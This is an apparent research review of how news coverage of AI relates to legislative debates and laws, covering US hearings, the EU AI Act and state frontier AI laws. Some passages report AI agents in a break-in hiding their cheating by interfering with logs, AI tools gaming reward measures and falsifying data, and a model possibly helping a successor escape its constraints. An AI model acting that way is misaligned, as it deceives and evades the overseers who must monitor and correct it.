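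Even when the documents mentioned ethical concerns, they often made no specific proposals to address them. Schiff suggests several reasons. Officials could propose technical fixes for privacy, but reducing inequality might conflict with the goal of promoting innovation. Agencies also tended to rely on their usual methods. Some documents justified trustworthy AI as a way to persuade more consumers to use it, which turned an ethical goal into an economic one. Governments can therefore adopt a frame from public debate but lose much of its original purpose.

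State legislators took up AI before the surge in news that followed ChatGPT. They introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). Coverage in three leading national newspapers had peaked in 2019 and then fallen, so legislators don't seem to have needed a wave of national news to take up AI, though local reporting may still have mattered.

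Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators' offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both parties broadly supported action at first. Fewer than 2 percent of the 7,355 legislators they invited responded, but the sample resembled state legislators as a whole, except that it had slightly more Republicans.

They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue joins. Sponsors could avoid a fight by choosing a less divisive policy area, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. For example, a sponsor might present a bill on biased software as being about insurance pricing instead of racial justice. The tactic became harder to use as lobbying grew more coordinated, proposals became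 stricter, and AI became tied to issues the parties already disputed.

The study gives a reason to expect the influence of news on legislators to change, though it didn't test that influence. In 2020, an article about a biased algorithm might have interested legislators from both parties, because neither had a settled position. By 2026, NOTUS found a strikingly partisan split among members of Congress. The same article might now persuade members of one party while members of the other dismiss it.

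### Parliaments before and after ChatGPT

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that debates about AI increased steeply after ChatGPT's release in all four legislatures it studied: the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. The study used transcripts from 2014 to 2024. Concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase, whereas Schiff's earlier study found a significant link between news attention and congressional attention only for innovation.

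This doesn't show that ethics coverage began to influence legislators after 2022. ChatGPT gave reporters and politicians the same new product to talk about, and both could try it themselves. The European Parliament was also working on the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, so its members would have debated AI in 2023 regardless of news coverage.

Suter and colleagues also found that the US emphasized defense, Singapore emphasized economic innovation and workers' skills, and the EU emphasized ethical governance. Swiss politicians discussed AI less, and mostly in connection with regulation. ChatGPT was much the same everywhere, so these differences must have other sources, such as each country's industries and institutions. National news could be one of them, but the researchers didn't compare the parliamentary speeches with news coverage.

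More debate about AI didn't necessarily bring new ideas. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes research by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer on parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. Confidence that governments could control AI and calls for coordinated regulation appeared throughout the period, and ChatGPT's release barely changed them. Together with the rise in debates, this fits the classic view that agenda-setting changes priorities more than opinions, though AI was also the subject of a bill.

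*Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) compares German newspaper articles with debates in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, from before ChatGPT's release. It covers 2,865 articles from two quality newspapers and 356 contributions to debates between November 2017 and November 2019. A keyword analysis found that technology dominated the newspaper articles. Members of parliament put more emphasis on government operations, international cooperation, civil rights, labor and education.

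The parties also connected AI to their usual concerns. The Greens linked it to the environment and transportation, while the far-right Alternative for Germany linked it to law and crime. News might have prompted a debate without determining what each party said in it, but Lemke and colleagues didn't test whether coverage came before the debates. The contrast with the newspapers depends partly on the method. When the researchers coded the debates by hand, they found that every party connected AI strongly with technology.

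Academics led the debate about AI in Swedish newspapers while politicians stayed relatively silent, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched leading newspapers for opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14.

Opinion pages are an imperfect measure of political interest, because editors choose what to print and a legislator can work on AI without writing for a newspaper. But Bruinsma and colleagues also describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI, and note that the EU had taken the lead on regulation. National legislators may have little reason to respond to news coverage of AI when another legislature is writing the main law.

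## What do legislators discuss when they take up AI?

Members of the US Congress express the hopes and fears found in AI news, often in a single session. They also discuss deepfakes, jobs, privacy, cyberattacks and competition with China, and their emphasis changes with events and the party in charge. Some of these ideas may come from the news, but companies, researchers and campaigners also bring them directly to legislators, and nobody appears to have cleanly separated these influences.

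### Six Senate hearings on AI oversight

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Three hearings dealt with regulation in general, and the other three covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. The recordings total 15 hours.

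Leach used thematic analysis, which groups passages that express a similar idea. The passages were one to six lines long. Leach looked for assumptions about technology and progress that speakers seemed to share, especially ones that suited the industry, and found three:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** OpenAI's Sam Altman hoped for tools that could one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but said current systems couldn't. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of AI with human-level abilities at $14 quadrillion or more, about 220 times the value of the US stock market.
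- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle".
- **AI serves American interests and values.** Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven approach. Leach calls this assumption AI nationalism.

Senators sometimes repeated witnesses' claims without their caveats, as reporters later did with Jacob Coxon's warning. At the next hearing after Altman's testimony, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

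Leach argues that these assumptions made some remedies look sensible and others impossible. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of for the technology itself. Altman wanted any new law to spare small companies and researchers. Blumenthal rejected a pause in AI development by saying "I don't think it's going to happen", without saying it would be a bad idea.

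The evidence that industry supplied these ideas is weaker than Leach suggests. The paper's abstract says the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and its text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. But its appendix lists 21 witnesses:

| Affiliation in Leach's appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry plus academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
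| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| No link to the technology industry | 8 |

Industry was well represented, but the 13 witnesses with some link to it included critics such as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause.

Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". He can't have taken the metaphor from Dally's testimony, which came at the third hearing. Newspapers in three countries were also treating AI's impact as unavoidable at the time, so reporters, executives and senators may all have been repeating a common belief.

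Leach doesn't report whether a second person coded the passages or how often each idea came up, so readers can't tell how much of the 15 hours each idea filled. A researcher looking for assumptions about progress is less likely to record a frightened exchange as a theme. Leach concludes that the hearings obscured many of AI's existing harms, but two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes.

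### One hearing in May 2023

Participants raised very different concerns at the first of these hearings, on May 16, 2023. Blumenthal opened with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

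Blumenthal also quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and called job loss his own biggest nightmare. He turned an extinction warning into a more familiar worry, which is the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though this is only one exchange.

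Analysts disagree about how strict the proposed remedies were because they use different standards. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the hearing as a call for aggressive regulation, with new agencies, licenses and audits. Leach describes the industry's proposals in the series as highly limited and permissive. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Leach wants legislators to consider slowing AI down or limiting the power of the companies that build it. A licensing law could be too strict for R Street and still too weak for Leach, because the largest companies could get licenses and continue building AI.

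### From doomsday scenarios to the race with China

On December 6, 2023, senators held a closed forum called "Risk, Alignment & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Participants included OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Grapples With AI’s Existential Threats Amid Industry’s Dueling Narratives* (2023). Some observers called the subject a distraction from present harms. The forum was one of nine on AI that year, and senators held another on national security the same day, so fear of catastrophe had reached the Senate but did not dominate the series.

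By 2025 the emphasis had changed. On May 8 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain", and the R Street Institute reports that many of the legislators there made beating China a top priority. Sam Altman, who had asked for licensing two years earlier, now said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

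Between April and June 2025, an R Street Institute researcher testified at three House hearings. One was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, capable R1 model had surprised American politicians in January. Another was about the burden of European and state AI rules, and the third was about how the federal government could use more AI.

R Street calls this a "vibe shift", but its two main examples are hearings held by different committees, one chaired by a Democrat in 2023 and the other by a Republican in 2025, so the contrast partly reflects who chose the subject. President Trump had also replaced President Biden's cautious AI policy with one that promoted American dominance. News about DeepSeek probably helped make China the leading topic, but reporters had been writing about competition with China since at least 2017, so new coverage of that rivalry is not enough to explain why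 Congress turned to it in 2025.

Legislators have used the AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. In 2025 Cruz used it to argue for fewer restraints. A year later, members of both parties warned at a Senate hearing that the US could lose its lead unless it strengthened AI safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

### The House roundtable of April 2026

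On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with executives, academics and policy experts. A news report on the website of one participant, Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), carries a headline about "angst and fears of 'destruction'". Newsday also published the report, which describes what eight members said:

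| Member | Subject |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers using chatbots to handle sensitive government data |
| William Timmons (Republican) | Whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a person's likeness |
| John McGuire (Republican) | Military AI refusing to allow lethal action on moral grounds |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | AI in the war with Iran, energy use and climate |
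| Dave Min (Democrat) | A possible "revolution" if Congress ignores AI's effects |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Cures and economic growth, but disaster if Congress doesn't act |
| Eric Burlison (Republican) | Factory automation "like the closest thing to Star Trek" |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether the AI race is "engineering our own destruction" |

Only Crane asked about destruction, but that word made the headline. Most of the others raised a particular use of AI or a more ordinary political worry. A reporter chose which remarks to include, so the table isn't a full record.

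Many members were also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Their worry began with Anthropic's announcement, which they could have heard about from the news, the company or their own staff.

Robert Atkinson, an expert from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told legislators, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Some participants in the focus groups that Engagious held that summer also supported safeguards while doubting that AI would cause human extinction.

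### Hearings after the September alarm

Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The discussion was unusually concrete, though the title would suit a doom headline. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the chair, Josh Hawley, said he was unsure that AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents.

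Chris Painter, president of METR, gave the senators a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in. He said that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents and that those on the shared message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

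Much of the hearing was about who should pay for such damage. Hawley proposed the rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, explained that current law makes this difficult because criminal statutes usually require proof that a person intended the act, and an AI agent may break into a computer without being told to. Ohm suggested strict liability, under which a developer would be responsible for deaths or serious injuries even without intent or carelessness. He also wanted to let victims sue under the main federal law against hacking.

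Other witnesses wanted to prevent such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers work inside a company with the same access as its employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they use for safety research.

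In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo also made the most dramatic forecast, giving about a 50 percent chance that AI companies will automate their whole research process by the end of 2028. He said people would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI to tell them what was happening. He was warning about loss of control, but he also explained how it could happen and described measures Congress could take.

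Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described a more ordinary danger, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker toward the utility's controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, a problem that stories about runaway AI could easily leave out.

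When senators discussed the downsides of safeguards, they talked mostly about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China wouldn't slow down if the US did. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Neither side estimated how much a particular safeguard would delay American companies.

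Two House hearings in December also covered both hopes for AI and specific problems. The December 1 session was titled "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao testified there and compared AI's effect on mathematics to a new Industrial Revolution (*Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, 2026). He also said AI tools have gamed the measures used to reward them and even falsified data to reach their goals, and he asked for strenuous testing and regulation.

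The next day, Burlison, who had talked about Star Trek in April, asked where existing laws against fraud, theft and hacking fall short "before we start writing new ones". He also said Americans were very worried about how AI might use their data. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that witnesses proposed mandatory testing, incident reports and a legal duty to reduce grave risks. Shontel Brown, a Democrat on the subcommittee, called for stronger federal oversight and more protection for workers and communities, according to *Brown in AI Hearing* (Office of Rep. Shontel Brown, 2026).

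Hearing titles, like headlines, can mislead. Witnesses at both the "Rogue AI" and "Innovation at Work" hearings described specific failures and asked for oversight, although the first title sounds fearful and the second hopeful. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes a legislator who sought balance at an earlier House hearing on AI and biology. Dan Crenshaw said the panel had discussed "all sorts of scary things" and asked, "What about the good parts?"

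### The claim that Congress cannot keep up

Reporters often explain the lack of federal AI legislation by saying that Congress can't keep up with the technology. Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) argues that such coverage excuses inaction. Its examples include an NPR report that Congress had "a lot of catching up to do" and a *New Yorker* headline saying that Congress wants to regulate AI but doesn't know how.

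On this view, regulating AI takes moral judgment more than engineering knowledge. A legislator deciding whether police may use software to predict crime needs to know how the software affects people, but doesn't have to understand its code. Common Dreams points out that the European Union was moving ahead with AI rules although few of its leaders were computer scientists. It also objects to a *New York Times* article that compared AI to the railroads. Congress didn't need to understand steam engines to control railroad prices, though it took more than 50 years to control them.

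Common Dreams suggests that money is a better explanation. It cites a *Times* investigation that found 97 members of Congress with holdings in companies that their committees could affect. One was Don Beyer, whom reporters had praised for taking evening classes in AI. These holdings are a conflict of interest, but that doesn't show they affected anyone's decisions. Common Dreams also says that members who profit from AI stocks must be capable of learning about AI quickly, but people can buy Nvidia shares without understanding how chips work. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) reports that Ro Khanna, whom Common Dreams criticizes for owning AI stocks, led a House hearing on AI governance in September 2026.

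Leach cites a related argument by the scholar Nathan Schneider. If people believe that only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it, the companies that build it gain undue influence, because they employ many of the experts.

Common Dreams concedes that there are "kernels of truth" in the story that Congress can't keep up, and later hearings offer better evidence for it. Tao told the House that Congress needs more independent scientific advice and suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A revived office would also address Schneider's worry, because members could check companies' claims without relying on the companies.

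Legislators lack some information that even a computer scientist elected to the Senate wouldn't have. Senator Andy Kim said at the September hearing that policymakers don't know how many AI agents have caused incidents, because many incidents may never become public. Even specialists can't answer some other questions. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor models whose reasoning people can't read, and Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution.

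Lack of knowledge explains only some of the inaction. R Street compares AI legislation with federal privacy legislation, which both parties supported but which failed because they disagreed about liability and overriding state laws. Both disputes have returned with AI. Some leaders have also chosen not to act. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

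News coverage in 2026 didn't always excuse such choices. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, blamed "political intransigence in Washington". No study appears to have tested whether readers forgive Congress more easily when reporters blame its lack of expertise, so the charge that such coverage protects legislators is plausible but unproven.

### Lobbying, testimony and private briefings

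A senator who repeats a phrase from the news may have heard it elsewhere. The claim that Warden could become a hacker nobody can stop, for example, could have come from a newspaper, Warden's maker, a witness or a campaigner. Researchers can sometimes trace a claim by its details. Early reports of the Hugging Face break-in described a single agent, so a legislator who spoke of hundreds at that time would probably have had another source. Once reporters published the larger number, that detail no longer helped researchers identify the source.

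Lobbyists often work on details that news stories leave out. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Altman urged legislators to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject a requirement that the government approve models before release. A reader of either a hopeful or a fearful article might support government testing of AI without knowing that the companies' main concern was whether the government could then block a release.

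AI companies don't all want the same policies. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Lobbying can also fail to persuade legislators. Hawley said at the September hearing that he opposed both an antitrust exemption for AI companies and letting them write the rules.

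Some of the most important conversations happen in private. According to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Bernie Sanders also scheduled a private briefing for senators from both parties on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the break-in. News of the incident may have made senators more willing to attend, but they would have heard the details from someone who had investigated it.

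Committees choose their witnesses, so testimony partly depends on what legislators already think. Committees can't always get the witnesses they want, though. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August, House Democrats wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but only Johnson could arrange it. The Democrats sent OpenAI written questions, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

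The clearest case of extinction warnings reaching legislators directly comes from Britain. Three people from the campaign group ControlAI met members of Parliament and used the risk of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures. The theme that ranked last with the American public in Trippenbach and colleagues' test may therefore still persuade politicians in a private meeting. But a public statement of support commits a politician to less than a vote does, and those who agreed to meet ControlAI may already have been worried, perhaps because of the news.

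Campaigners could measure the effect of their briefings by meeting legislators in random order. If those briefed first began to mention extinction in debates while those still waiting did not, the briefings would be the likely cause, since both groups would have seen the same news.

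## Do AI laws follow the hopes and fears in the news?

AI laws seem to follow the news only loosely. Laws meant to prevent catastrophes are usually more specific than headlines about catastrophe, and the governments that passed them were also responding to present harms. Hopeful framing is easier to find in official texts, especially President Trump's executive orders. But incidents, earlier drafts, lobbying and elections can explain most of these texts at least as well as news coverage can.

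The fact that a law omits a problem is weak evidence that legislators ignored it. Many recent laws cover only frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Legislators may leave biased lending software out of a frontier law because another law already covers it. Testing whether one concern displaced another therefore requires looking at what else the same government did at the time.

### Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit

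After the extinction warnings of spring 2023, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI on October 30, and Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park two days later.

Biden's executive order on AI covered present harms as well as the catastrophes in the warnings. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, which was worried about weapons and cyberattacks. It also directed agencies to act on discrimination, fraud, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that month that hypothetical dangers were taking legislators' attention, welcomed how comprehensive the order was.

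The concern about discrimination predated ChatGPT. The R Street Institute complains of the "ominous tones" of Biden-era documents that called algorithmic systems "unsafe, ineffective, or biased". That phrase comes from a White House blueprint for AI rights published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The blueprint's language was fearful, but it described present harms, so it wasn't doom framing. Biden's staff could draw on it a year later regardless of news coverage.

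The Bletchley summit fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with severe dangers: misuse that threatens global safety, unpredictable jumps in ability and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, such as threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. An opinion piece on ConservativeHome, a British political website, said the summit had "jettisoned real-world concerns in favour of sci-fi narratives".

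Some of the real-world concerns in that piece were forecasts too. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million jobs at risk in Europe and the US. In 2023, nobody could confirm that estimate or a forecast of extinction. Job loss may have seemed more real because it is a more familiar danger.

The summit's organizers gave a reason for their agenda that was unrelated to the news. They said they didn't mean to play down misinformation, bias or automation, but thought other international bodies and national governments could handle them better. Britain already expected its existing regulators to apply principles such as fairness and transparency to AI in their own sectors, as ConservativeHome's writer acknowledged. This division of labor is sensible in principle, but whether it protected anyone depends on what those regulators then did.

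Another possibility is that officials used fear deliberately. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* quotes a participant at a Conservative Party conference event saying that only talk of "life and death" would bring people to the table. This is a single anonymous remark, but it describes politicians choosing a frame for their own purposes rather than reacting to one in the press.

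According to the same article, the talk of extinction provoked unions, researchers and civil society groups into holding their own events about AI at work and in society, which is close to the opposite of displacement. The government department in charge then publicly acknowledged a wider range of harms, including disruption to jobs. City AM's writer still thought Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had overlooked the workplace.

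The Bletchley summit also produced no law. The 28 countries that attended, including China, signed a declaration with the European Union that mentions bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. Biden's order bound federal agencies and some companies, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing its rules on both severe risks and present harms.

### The EU AI Act

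The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so news coverage after the release can't explain the law's basic design. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing. It mostly addressed present harms, and would have required companies to test their high-risk systems, keep records and let people oversee them.

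The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, came later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models" after ChatGPT appeared. The final law, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

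EU governments were working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. They agreed on their version of the AI Act on December 6, 2022, six days after the release, and it already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. Those provisions came before the excitement and alarm of 2023, although the timing of the act makes it look as if the news changed the law.

ChatGPT also exposed a gap in the draft law that legislators could see for themselves. The draft sorted AI by use, so it had no obvious place for a program that can write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack. That was a reason to amend the draft even for someone who had read only cheerful articles about ChatGPT.

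EU legislators added rules for powerful models without removing the rules on hiring, lending and policing. This is evidence against the idea that one subject simply replaces another in the text. But the additions took up negotiating time, and it's impossible to know how the negotiators would otherwise have used it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first major attempt by an American state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. The legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as a mass-casualty attack or at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents.

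Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, even when people used them for harmless tasks, and ignored smaller models used in risky settings. His objection resembles the complaint that fear of catastrophe leads people to overlook ordinary failures. But much of the industry had lobbied against the bill, so he may have had other reasons for the veto.

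The same legislature also addressed present harms. That month Newsom signed other AI bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes and digital copies of performers. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, the successor to SB 1047, and two weeks after that he signed a law on companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend would.

SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. After vetoing that bill, Newsom commissioned a report from AI experts, who recommended more transparency. The veto, the experts' report and the companies' objections explain the shift better than any known change in the tone of the news.

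New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes the New York law and compares it with the other two, while the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, explains the audits that make the Illinois law different:

| Measure | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care, ability to shut models down, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
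| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws reflect fear of AI, but they target harms narrower than extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists ways this could happen, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes its developer's control. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes harm that builds up gradually. Biased lending software could cost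 borrowers billions of dollars over ten years without meeting it.

The rules on incident reports are just as specific. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws generally require developers to report an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or if a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. Suppose Warden leaves its test network and enters a hospital's computers without damaging anything. Its developer might have to report this only if Warden had hidden what it was doing.

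A June 2026 draft federal law differed on both points. It didn't require actual harm, but it didn't list deception either. The people who wrote these definitions argued about failure modes in more detail than most reporters do.

The state laws are weaker on trade-offs. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies the cost, but the texts don't estimate how much compliance costs large companies or how much danger it prevents. A law that specifies the system, the failure, the responsible company and the safeguard can still require little. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework and must publish and follow it, but the state doesn't set a level of safety that the framework has to reach.

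Ordinary politics explains much of why some states pass AI laws and others don't. In an interview on the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when inflation or unemployment rose, and more likely when Democrats controlled the whole state government. Asked about the public debate over human extinction and mass unemployment, Parinandi said legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem."

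Those data end around the time of ChatGPT's release, and Parinandi warned that they were already dated. Still, Democrats controlled California, New York and Illinois when the three frontier laws passed. People in Texas and Florida could read the same national news about AI, so the news alone can't explain why these three states acted first.

Parinandi found no sign that states were copying one another in the early years. That has probably changed. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. A legislator in Illinois who wanted a frontier AI law by 2026 could borrow much of the text from California, whether or not the news about AI was frightening at the time.

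### Growth and the race with China

Hopeful framing appears in official texts almost word for word. When Trump replaced Biden's order in January 2025, he declared a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month, Vice President JD Vance predicted disaster for the industry, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The R Street Institute quotes both statements.

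The election explains this change more directly than the news does. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation. Hopeful articles about AI may have made that promise more popular, but so might donations, a general dislike of regulation, or the fact that Biden had signed the order.

Supporters of lighter rules also wanted to block state laws. They argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A Senate rule keeps measures unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving certain broadband funds, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

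The moratorium threatened rules on present harms more directly than any of the measures against catastrophe did. It would have covered more than laws on frontier models, including Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. People who worry that dramatic AI stories crowd out protection from everyday harms have at least as much reason to worry about the hopeful stories as the frightening ones.

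Supporters of the moratorium did discuss the downsides of safeguards, which critics say AI news leaves out. But they rarely said how much a given state law would delay a given company, or how that delay would help China. They also tended to leave out the downsides of having no rules.

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes his next major order, in June 2026, as building on the December one.

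### The June 2026 executive order

The June order combines hopeful language with a response to a specific danger. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump says America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Most of the order's instructions are about hacking. Trump told agencies to strengthen their cyber defenses, make security tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can find and fix software flaws.

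The order also created a voluntary system for examining new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure. Some summaries, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), say 30 days before public release, which could be later.

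Trump named a failure mode and an oversight mechanism, but the order doesn't mention discrimination, deepfakes or job loss. Fraud comes up only through the criminal laws that prosecutors are to enforce against people who use AI to break into computers. The order is the narrowest of the major American texts on AI, and the main danger it addresses is hacking rather than extinction.

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 is the most likely cause of the shift in the AI policy debate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the announcement brought a "remarkable shift", most noticeably among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. The news reported the announcement to the public, but officials could also learn about the model's abilities from Anthropic and their own experts. A company's claim about its own product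 started the shift, as critics of criti-hype would expect, but an outside review of the public evidence also found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws.

Bargaining with companies probably shaped the AI executive order too. The White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government 90 days of access instead of 30, and some people in the industry wanted 14. A change in news coverage is a less likely reason for cutting two months from the access period in a matter of days.

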